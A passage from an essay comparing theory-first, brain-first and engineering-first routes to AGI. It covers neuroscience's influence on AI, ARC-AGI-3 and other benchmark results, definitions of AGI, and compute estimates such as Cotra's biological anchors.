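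This fits Zador and colleagues' complaint that exchanges between neuroscience and AI have become much rarer, and that the guidance AI still gets from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings. However, citations can understate influence because researchers seldom cite ideas that everyone takes for granted. Engineers who use convolutional networks, for example, seldom cite the studies of cat vision that helped inspire them. Citations can also overstate influence, since researchers sometimes mention the brain in an introduction and then ignore it.

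AI has also influenced neuroscience. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) compares AI-related papers in neuroscience with the rest of the field and finds that the two groups' citation patterns have grown more alike. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist who contributed to Fellous and colleagues' report, uses language models as a kind of laboratory animal, because no other species has human language. Her group found that activity inside language models resembles activity in the human brain during language processing. Engineers had built the models before anyone made that comparison. Some people who have re-examined the history conclude that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain and that more ideas have gone from AI to neuroscience than the reverse.

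### Should neuroscience guide the next steps?

Hassabis and colleagues, who all worked at DeepMind, argue that it makes sense to study the brain because it certainly works, while probably very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine do. They expect the brain to suggest new algorithms and to support existing ones. If an algorithm performs poorly but neuroscientists find it at the core of the brain, engineers have a reason to keep working on it.

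"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" treats biological plausibility as a guide rather than a requirement, and looks to the brain for goals and algorithms, not exact circuits. This position is modest and reasonable. Finding an algorithm in the brain may be a reason to persist with it, but failing to find one there is a poor reason to give it up, as backpropagation shows. Demis Hassabis, the paper's lead author, has a doctorate in neuroscience and chose the direction of research at DeepMind, which produced several of the paper's best recent examples. Another laboratory might have reached the same results by a different path.

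Zador and colleagues make the bolder argument that a machine that matched an animal's abilities would be most of the way to human intelligence, because abstract thought evolved recently and rests on much older abilities to perceive, move and cope with surprises. They propose an *embodied Turing test*, in which an artificial beaver, for example, must build dams in a way observers can't distinguish from a real beaver's. Neuroscientists already have detailed recordings of the movements and brain activity of worms, flies and mice, which could guide the design of such machines.

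Language models have since become much better at conversation, programming and mathematics without first acquiring the abilities of a mouse. This is evidence against the order in which Zador and colleagues expected these abilities to develop, but machines may still need a mouse's abilities eventually. Fellous and colleagues suggest that general intelligence requires a body, partly because all the agreed examples have bodies. Those examples are also all made of living cells, so the same reasoning would rule out computers.

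Ganguli thinks neuroscience and AI advance together, and his best example is reinforcement learning. Experiments on conditioning suggested an algorithm, which then changed how neuroscientists interpret dopamine. He hopes that both fields will find general laws of intelligence, and he thinks AI researchers still have much to learn because people can learn from far fewer examples than AI systems need. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games of Go. A person would have to play about 450 games a day for 30 years to match that. But in 2018 Ganguli also thought that training networks from random starting weights was probably an infeasible path to more human-like intelligence. Language models start that way and have gone much further than his remark suggested.

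Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument on the other side in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems because it helps at first, but that general methods outperform these systems as computation becomes cheaper, because they can use more of it. He gives four examples.

- Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess.
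- In Go, search and learning from self-play overtook programs built on human knowledge about 20 years later.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.
- In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

This lesson still allows builders to borrow from neuroscience. Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, and wants builders to supply only methods for discovering them. A learning algorithm copied from the brain would be one such method. He also acknowledges that modern vision systems keep convolution, which came partly from Hubel and Wiesel's work. His own best-known algorithm came from studying animals.

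A method needs more than generality and the ability to use a lot of computation. Levin search has both, but no realistic increase in computing power will make it practical for large problems. Somebody still has to find a general method that improves quickly enough to be usable, and Sutton's lesson doesn't explain how to do that.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models are a good example of his lesson, because they depend on human knowledge in text as well as on computation. He prefers machines that learn from their own experience. He also said that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, a view very close to that of Zador and colleagues.

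### Recent projects modelled on the brain

Some engineers still copy the brain quite closely. Fellous and colleagues mention a recent emulation of the fly connectome on Loihi 2, an experimental Intel chip whose units communicate in spikes. Other groups build cameras that, like some cells in the visual system, respond to changes in brightness instead of recording complete frames. These cameras and chips can save a lot of energy, but Cornelia Fermüller, one of Fellous's co-authors, says this work has so far been limited to relatively low-level tasks.

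DeepMind's *elastic weight consolidation*, from 2017, borrows a principle from the brain, not a circuit. Neuroscientists had found that some synapses become harder to change after an animal learns a task, which seems to protect the memory. The algorithm estimates which weights matter most for an old task and makes them harder to change while the network learns a new one. This reduces forgetting, but Fellous and colleagues still list lifelong learning as an open problem for language models. Neuroscience may have most to offer here, since people learn this way every day.

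A 2025 project shows why claims of brain inspiration need testing. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, built a small network with a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for details, and compared this design to the brain. The network did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and the score hardly changed. Much of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly.

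### Birds and aeroplanes

People who think AI can do without neuroscience often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. In one online debate, a participant added that aeroplanes would fly just as well if birds had never existed. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that being able to weigh, measure and watch birds probably sped up the invention of flight. The two claims are compatible, because how an aeroplane stays up doesn't depend on how people found the design.

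Ganguli separates flight into two problems. Birds and aeroplanes produce thrust, the force that moves them forwards, in different ways, but their wings produce lift in the same way. The comparison therefore supports copying some things and not others, but an engineer can't tell from it in advance which to copy.

Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter in May 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. He and his brother Orville controlled their gliders by twisting the wings, but they had already tested the idea on a kite in 1899, so the letter doesn't show that it came from buzzards. In 1941 Orville recalled that they had watched birds closely, but he could think of nothing they had first learned that way. By his account, they worked out a principle and then looked to see whether birds used it. He was remembering events from about forty years earlier, but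 his account resembles the story of dopamine.

The brothers also learned from birds indirectly. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied storks, measured the lift of curved surfaces and published his results in 1889. The Wrights used his figures, but their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box about 1.8 metres long and tested about 200 model wings. Their measurements led them to longer, narrower wings, and the 1902 glider flew far better. They used an engine and propellers for thrust instead of flapping wings.

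The LessWrong commenter is therefore probably right that birds helped, since birds proved that heavy things can fly and led Lilienthal to curved wings. Nobody can say how many years this saved. Copying the whole bird would have been slower. The first human-powered aircraft to stay up by flapping its wings flew in 2010, for about 20 seconds.

Flight isn't a good example for the theory-first route either. The Wrights relied mainly on measurements, and the mathematical theory of lift became useful to designers only later, contrary to the same online participant's claim that aeroplanes fly because people had worked out a theory of aerodynamics. Colin Hales, the engineer and neuroscientist who wrote the article on artificial brain tissue in The Conversation, emphasises this order of events. He says people cooked with fire before they had a theory of combustion and flew before they understood the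 detailed physics of flight. He wants to build the brain's physics into a machine in the same way and find out afterwards how it works.

Hales also argues that computing alone will never be enough, since a pilot who "flies" from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne. His analogy works only if a simulation can't reproduce thinking, just as it can't reproduce flying. Every idea that AI has successfully borrowed from neuroscience so far has run on ordinary chips, so these borrowings don't support the stronger claim that a machine must reproduce brain physics.

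The comparison with flight also makes studying the brain look easier than it is. Lilienthal could see the curve of a stork's wing and measure it with simple tools. Even a complete wiring map of the brain would not directly show its learning algorithm.

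## Are today's AI systems general enough to settle the question?

Nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm, including the engineers who build the largest AI models. If one of their models already has general intelligence, people can build AGI without that knowledge, even if doing so is expensive. Whether any model qualifies depends on how well it handles unfamiliar situations and how much a machine must do to count as AGI.

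### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation presents 135 simple video games that test how well a player learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and each move is a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Only 25 are public, and the private ones are harder and work in mostly different ways.

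Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore about people as a group, and a typical person might fail at some of them. The score for each level compares the number of moves:

$$\text{score}=\left(\frac{\text{moves a typical successful person needed}}{\text{moves the AI needed}}\right)^2$$

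A model that needs 100 moves where a person needed 10 scores 1%, so trying everything is a poor strategy. The foundation limits the credit for beating people and gives later levels more weight.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one set-up and 99.9% on another.

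The two set-ups differ in the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. With the foundation's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long sessions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much these features helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than Astra got with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. TNW also corrects a comparison that it and many other outlets had repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard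 harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

The 99.9% seems a fair measure of the whole system, since OpenAI's features are for general use and people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. A harness built for particular games is different. One such harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left its score at 0% on another.

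Astra also learned quickly. With OpenAI's features, it needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as calling this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Even so, ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently, and these games cover a small part of that. Their rules never change and each has a definite goal, unlike most of what people deal with.

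Practice may also explain part of the result. The foundation believes that some models did well on its two earlier tests because they had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' colour numbering without being told it. A company could also generate practice games similar to ARC-AGI-3's. The foundation doesn't accuse OpenAI of this, and it made the private games unlike the public ones to limit the benefit of such practice, but outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data.

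### Long tasks and paid work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this length at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and three and a half hours for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours, or two working days, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. This is fast progress, but a model that fails half of all two-day tasks would still need a lot of supervision.

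OpenAI's 2025 GDPval test covers a wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the expert in about 71% of comparisons. These tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, whereas people in most jobs have to find out what needs doing.

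Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the test. GPT-5.5 ranked first in April 2026, but the rating only compares models with one another. GPT-5.5 also had the company's highest score for answering factual questions correctly, but it was worse than the best models at avoiding made-up answers. A person who knew that much would usually be better at recognizing what they didn't know.

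### How the definition decides the verdict

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, using a psychological theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

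| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

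In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5's 57% as their main current result, although much stronger models had appeared since. Reasoning and vision have probably improved most. The score of zero for storing memories is harder to raise because of how the models work. The tests check, for example, whether a system remembers the end of a story it read yesterday. A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so anything it appears to remember has to come from text that another program puts back into its input.

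Hendrycks and colleagues regard such text as a workaround that hides a weakness and fails on tasks that take weeks. Henry Molaison had a similar weakness. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. His IQ remained above average, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. His case supports treating memory as a separate ability and shows how much intelligence can survive without it.

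The equal weights are open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can score nine points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average with a measure of how well the abilities hold together. The choice of formula matters because multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with 90% overall and no lasting memory would be badly impaired. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the ten abilities cover many kinds of task but don't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. ARC-AGI-3 tests such transfer, but in a much narrower setting.

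The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, uses a far more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). An AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No human meets this standard, since even an outstanding tax lawyer is usually a poor chemist. A machine that could do everything a well-educated adult can do would score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but still fail the institute's test. A machine is less likely to pass the institute's test but score below 100% under theirs, because many of those occupations require people to learn on the job for years.

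The institute's definition suits forecasts of how AI will affect jobs, but it is too demanding for judging whether a machine can have general intelligence at about the human level. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues suits that question better. As far as anyone has measured, today's models meet neither definition.

### Do current models already qualify?

Some researchers set a lower bar for generality. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 electronic computer that was slow and awkward by later standards but still general-purpose. On this view, a system is general if it can do a wide range of tasks, and later models only do them better.

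The evidence for their position is much better than it was in 2023. Astra worked out the rules of games without being told them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and beat the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. Few people could solve the conjecture. It's hard to call a system narrow when it does both and also writes legal briefs.

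Yann LeCun thinks that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, because text contains too little information about the physical world. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies have spent billions of dollars and recorded millions of miles on self-driving cars. This comparison is good evidence of a gap in learning physical skills. But Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave such skills out of their definition of general intelligence, and a paralysed person is no less intelligent for being unable to drive. The example therefore counts against current models only if the gap extends to thinking.

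Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise badly to cases unlike their training data. In Go, for example, an amateur named Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in 2023 against a program far stronger than any human, by slowly surrounding its stones in a way its usual opponents never tried. Other researchers had found the trick by training another program to look for weaknesses. The Go program was not a language model, but its losses show that superhuman results don't guarantee the understanding a human champion would have.

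Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that rising test scores prove little because models have often seen the answers or the tests are flawed. Their criticism of the tests has some force, though it applies less to tests built from private, recently invented games. Their main argument relies on too high a standard for AGI, because a machine doesn't have to model human behaviour exactly to achieve its goals, any more than a person does.

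Current models have a good deal of general intelligence, judged by the range of what they can do and learn. They still fall short of the human level, mainly because they don't retain what they learn on a task and are unreliable over long stretches of work. They therefore don't yet prove that people can build AGI without understanding the brain. But they do show that a machine can master conversation, advanced mathematics or an unfamiliar game without the brain's learning algorithm.

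### Why does a model need so many words?

Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, judges intelligence by how widely a system can adapt and how little data and energy it needs to do so. For him, AGI is an artificial scientist that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan useful experiments and work out causes. He argues that better hardware made the growth of language models possible, and that the bottlenecks are now sample efficiency and energy efficiency.

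Bennett explains the importance of sample efficiency with two people who watch the same three demonstrations of how to mend a table. Both can then mend tables, but the faster learner can also mend something the other can't, such as a chair. A slow learner therefore does worst with unusual cases, which by definition come with few examples. Bennett concluded that models like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty. If Astra is such a model, its results are evidence against "always". But Bennett classes systems that reason step by step as hybrids, and he expects AGI to combine several methods.

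Language models use training data inefficiently compared with children. In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues reported on day-long recordings from American homes, in which young children heard about 12,000 words a day from adults. At that rate, a child would hear about 44 million words by the age of ten. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token, or roughly 250,000 times as many as the child would hear.

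$$\frac{1.1\times10^{13}\ \text{words read by the model}}{4.4\times10^{7}\ \text{words heard by the child}}\approx250{,}000$$

The ratio depends on the person and the model. For a 20-year-old who has also read for an hour a day since the age of ten, and so has taken in about 140 million words, the ratio falls to about 80,000. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio for a ten-year-old to about 600,000. Some of the extra text is needed for breadth, since no ten-year-old knows contract law or writes in dozens of languages, but breadth can't explain the whole gap. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train models on at most 100 million words, and the best of these models learn a lot of English grammar but don't come close to a teenager's knowledge or reasoning.

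Defenders of the models have three replies. One is that evolution did much of the child's learning in advance. But the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of what a model learns from trillions of words. Its 750 megabytes could store about 125 million words of text, while DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up roughly 900 times as much space even at one byte each. Evolution could still have given children a much better way of learning, along with some expectations about objects, places and other people. That would explain the gap, but engineers would still have to find that way of learning or make up for it with data.

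Another reply is that children learn through *senses other than hearing*. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\ \text{seconds}\times2\times10^{7}\ \text{bytes per second}\approx10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

This was about 50 times the text in the largest training sets at that time. The assumed rate may be too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, which for two eyes would give $1.4\times10^{14}$ bytes. DeepSeek-V3's training text comes to about $6\times10^{13}$ bytes, so even on the lower estimate the child receives more raw data than the model. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason well. Vision may help a great deal with learning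 about the physical world, but children don't need it to learn a language from so few words.

The most convincing reply is that models can learn from a prompt, the text they receive when someone uses them. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later research suggested that such models learn mostly from the example sentences and little from the grammatical explanations. Astra's games are stronger evidence, because Astra had to collect the examples itself and needed fewer than most people do.

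A trained model can learn some new things as efficiently as a person. Its training on trillions of words then seems comparable to evolution and childhood combined, rather than childhood alone, and the developer pays for it only once. But people keep what they learn, while a model that has mastered a game has to start again in the next session unless someone saves its notes. Even then, accumulated notes may not be a substitute for skill.

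*Energy efficiency* has not improved similarly. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished. It estimated that the electricity needed to match the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Even if only 1% of Astra's price went on electricity, Astra used about 5,000 times as much energy per game as a brain. This supports Bennett's concern about energy but doesn't bear on whether Astra's intelligence is general.

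### Is learning from people intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish. If the proof is correct, better models and more data would not help. It concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She only has to find, with a reasonable chance of success, a program of limited size that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than guessing would.

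The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, which puts it in a class of problems that computer scientists believe, but have not proved, to have no fast general solution.

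1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method that always works.
2. Give it the labelled strings from the puzzle, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings.
4. If the program does better than chance, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, none does.

Dr Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. That is supposed to be impossible, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems can only be "decoys", which look human-like until someone tests them rigorously.

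*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the mistake in the second step. The proof starts with data about human behaviour and then replaces it with the puzzle's strings, which can follow almost any pattern. A method that learns from human behaviour doesn't have to work on those strings. Guerzhoy shows that the same argument would "prove" that no machine can learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, the collection on which AlexNet succeeded in 2012, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. Children are another counterexample, since they learn human behaviour in a few years, largely from examples.

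Guerzhoy sees several obstacles to repairing the proof. Anyone attempting it would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, show that the resulting data are hard to learn, and account for the built-in preferences of particular learners. Convolutional networks, for example, learn photographs easily because their structure suits photographs. One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any procedure in their heads, including ones whose results are practically impossible to predict from examples, such as encryption. But people's working memory is small, and they usually carry out long procedures on paper, where a learner could see the steps.

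Even a repaired proof would leave the practical question open. It would show how the difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, but not how hard the task is in the situations people actually face. The theorem is also about imitating people, but an AGI could achieve its goals in ways no person would.

Neerlandistiek (2024) reports a weaker version of the theorem, which says that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is easier to accept, although the missing assumptions are mainly about the data. No fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, so any machine that learns quickly from people must have some structure that suits what people do. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that engineers will find a structure good enough for AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues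 that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

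## Can the costs of theory, neuroscience and engineering be compared?

Nobody has built an AGI yet, so nobody knows the full cost of any of the three routes. The table lists the known and estimated costs, and separates discovery costs from running costs.

| Route | What it has produced | Discovery cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-first, up to AIXI | A definition of intelligence | A few researchers' time, probably under $20 million | Infinite for AIXI; beyond the universe's capacity for AIXItl with 50-byte programs |
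| Theory-first, up to an efficient design | Nothing yet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brain-first, by finding the learning algorithm | Partial findings | Unknown | Unknown; Byrnes thinks one gaming PC would probably do |
| Brain-first, by emulating a whole brain | Maps and partial models of small brains | Tens of billions of dollars, by Schons's estimate | Unknown |
| Engineering-first | Models with a good deal of general intelligence, below the human level | Tens of billions of dollars a year; the remaining cost is unknown | From very little for a short answer to hundreds of dollars for a hard game |
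| Evolution | The human brain | About 600 million years of animals with nervous systems | About 20 watts |

The $20 million is a guess, enough to pay ten researchers $200,000 a year each for ten years. Developing AIXI probably cost less. The engineering figure is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

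AIXI took little effort to write down, but it is impossible to run. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, which runs on little energy. The argument for an easy theoretical route combines AIXI's ease of discovery with the brain's low energy use, although no single row of the table has both. Finding these advantages in separate systems is no reason to expect them together in one.

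The mismatch arises partly because something has to search for good ways of predicting and acting, and this search can happen at different stages. AIXI does all of it when it has to make a decision, whereas evolution did much of it before any human was born, and AI companies do most of it in experiments and training. A better method can make the search much shorter, so AGI may not require a lot of resources overall.

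### Twenty years of a brain and one training run

Energy seems the easiest resource to compare, because both brains and computers use it and people can measure it in the same units. A year has about 8,766 hours, so a 20-watt brain uses this much in 20 years:

$$20\ \text{W}\times 20\times 8{,}766\ \text{h}\approx 3.5\ \text{million watt-hours}=3.5\ \text{megawatt-hours}$$

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy a human brain uses from birth to the age of 20 would cost about $280 as electricity. The final training of xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 310,000 megawatt-hours, enough for nearly 90,000 brains over the same period.

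Most of the gap comes from the amount of computation. If the brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, it does about $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 20 years, and Grok 4's training took roughly 800 times as much. Each operation in training also used about 110 times as much energy as one in the brain. A different estimate of the brain's speed would change how the gap divides between these two factors, but not its total size.

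Whether 90,000 is a fair figure depends on what it includes. A brain can't live without a body, and a whole person uses about 100 watts, which reduces the ratio to about 18,000. Copying matters even more, because xAI has to train the model only once and can then run many copies. If those copies did the work of more than 90,000 educated people, training them would have taken less energy per worker than training people does.

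Energy use varies so much between tasks that no single figure can represent it. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person needed ten minutes to write the same answer, their brain would use about 14 times as much energy as the data centre. But on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra probably used thousands of times as much energy as a human player's brain.

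The energy used for each answer should also include a share of the energy used in training. A training run like Grok 4's would add about 3 watt-hours per answer if spread over 100 billion answers, or 13 times what Google reported for the answer itself, but only 0.3 watt-hours if spread over a trillion. The energy used per task therefore depends partly on how much people use the model, which has nothing to do with how well anyone understands intelligence.

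### A lifetime and an evolutionary history in FLOP

The best-known attempt to compare the routes by computation is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). It estimated how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its "anchors" are quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation is needed. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Carlsmith studied the brain.

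The smallest is the computation in one person's upbringing. Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times10^{9}\ \text{s}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Carlsmith's wider range for the brain would make this anything from $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$.

For evolution, she counts the computation in the brains of all animals since the first neurons. They appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps $10^{4}$ FLOP/s, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time:

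$$10^{16}\ \text{s}\times10^{21}\ \text{animals}\times10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Nematodes matter because there are so many of them. By this estimate, they do about as much computing in total as all the world's people. Cotra says she did not investigate these figures very thoroughly.

All the large training runs so far are close to the bottom of this range. Training took about 3 human lifetimes of computation for DeepSeek-V3, about 20 for GPT-4 and about 500 for Grok 4. By June 2025 developers had trained more than 30 models with over $10^{25}$ FLOP each, or ten lifetimes, according to Longterm Wiki. But on Cotra's figures, the animals of the past together performed $10^{25}$ FLOP every second, so Grok 4's training corresponds to less than a minute of evolution. At Grok 4's price of about a dollar for $10^{18}$ FLOP, a lifetime of computation would cost $1 million, and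 repeating evolution would cost about a billion times what the world economy produces in a year.

### From FLOP to dates

Cotra did not think that either extreme was the likeliest guide. She gave most weight to the idea that developers would train a neural network somewhat larger than a brain, using $10^{16}$ FLOP for each second of its experience. The cost then depends on how many examples the network needs and how long each one lasts:

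$$\text{training FLOP}=\text{FLOP per second}\times\text{seconds per example}\times\text{number of examples}$$

The length of an example, which Cotra calls the *effective horizon length*, is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for learning to run a business, because a good decision can take that long to show results. If the network needs $3\times10^{13}$ examples of 32 seconds each, training takes about $10^{31}$ FLOP, and examples lasting a year would take a million times as much. The horizon length was Cotra's largest uncertainty, so she divided the neural-network idea into three hypotheses and gave each a probability.

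| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns roughly as a child does, with a large allowance for being worse at it | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples last up to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | $3\times10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
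| Long horizon | Examples typically last about a year | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes about as much computation as evolution did | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more | – | 10% |

She also reduced the probability of the lowest amounts, reasoning that if $10^{23}$ FLOP had been enough, some company would already have trained such a model and become very rich.

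To get dates, she projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed. Suppose a developer can afford the equivalent of $10^{32}$ FLOP in some year. That would probably be enough under the lifetime or short-horizon hypothesis but too little under most of the others, so the chance that transformative AI is affordable by then is about a quarter. Repeating this for every year gives a forecast. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the work by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

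### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue that includes imaginary versions of earlier forecasters. One is Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would come with them. In 2008 a computer reached the speed he had in mind, but human-level AI did not follow.

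Yudkowsky thinks Moravec was wrong to assume that a given amount of computation always yields the same amount of intelligence, because how much computation AGI needs depends on how much its builders know. Evolution, which has no foresight, provides one example of how much was needed, but he thinks this tells human engineers almost nothing because they work so differently that "the resource gets consumed differently". The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky argues that the same inference from computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy.

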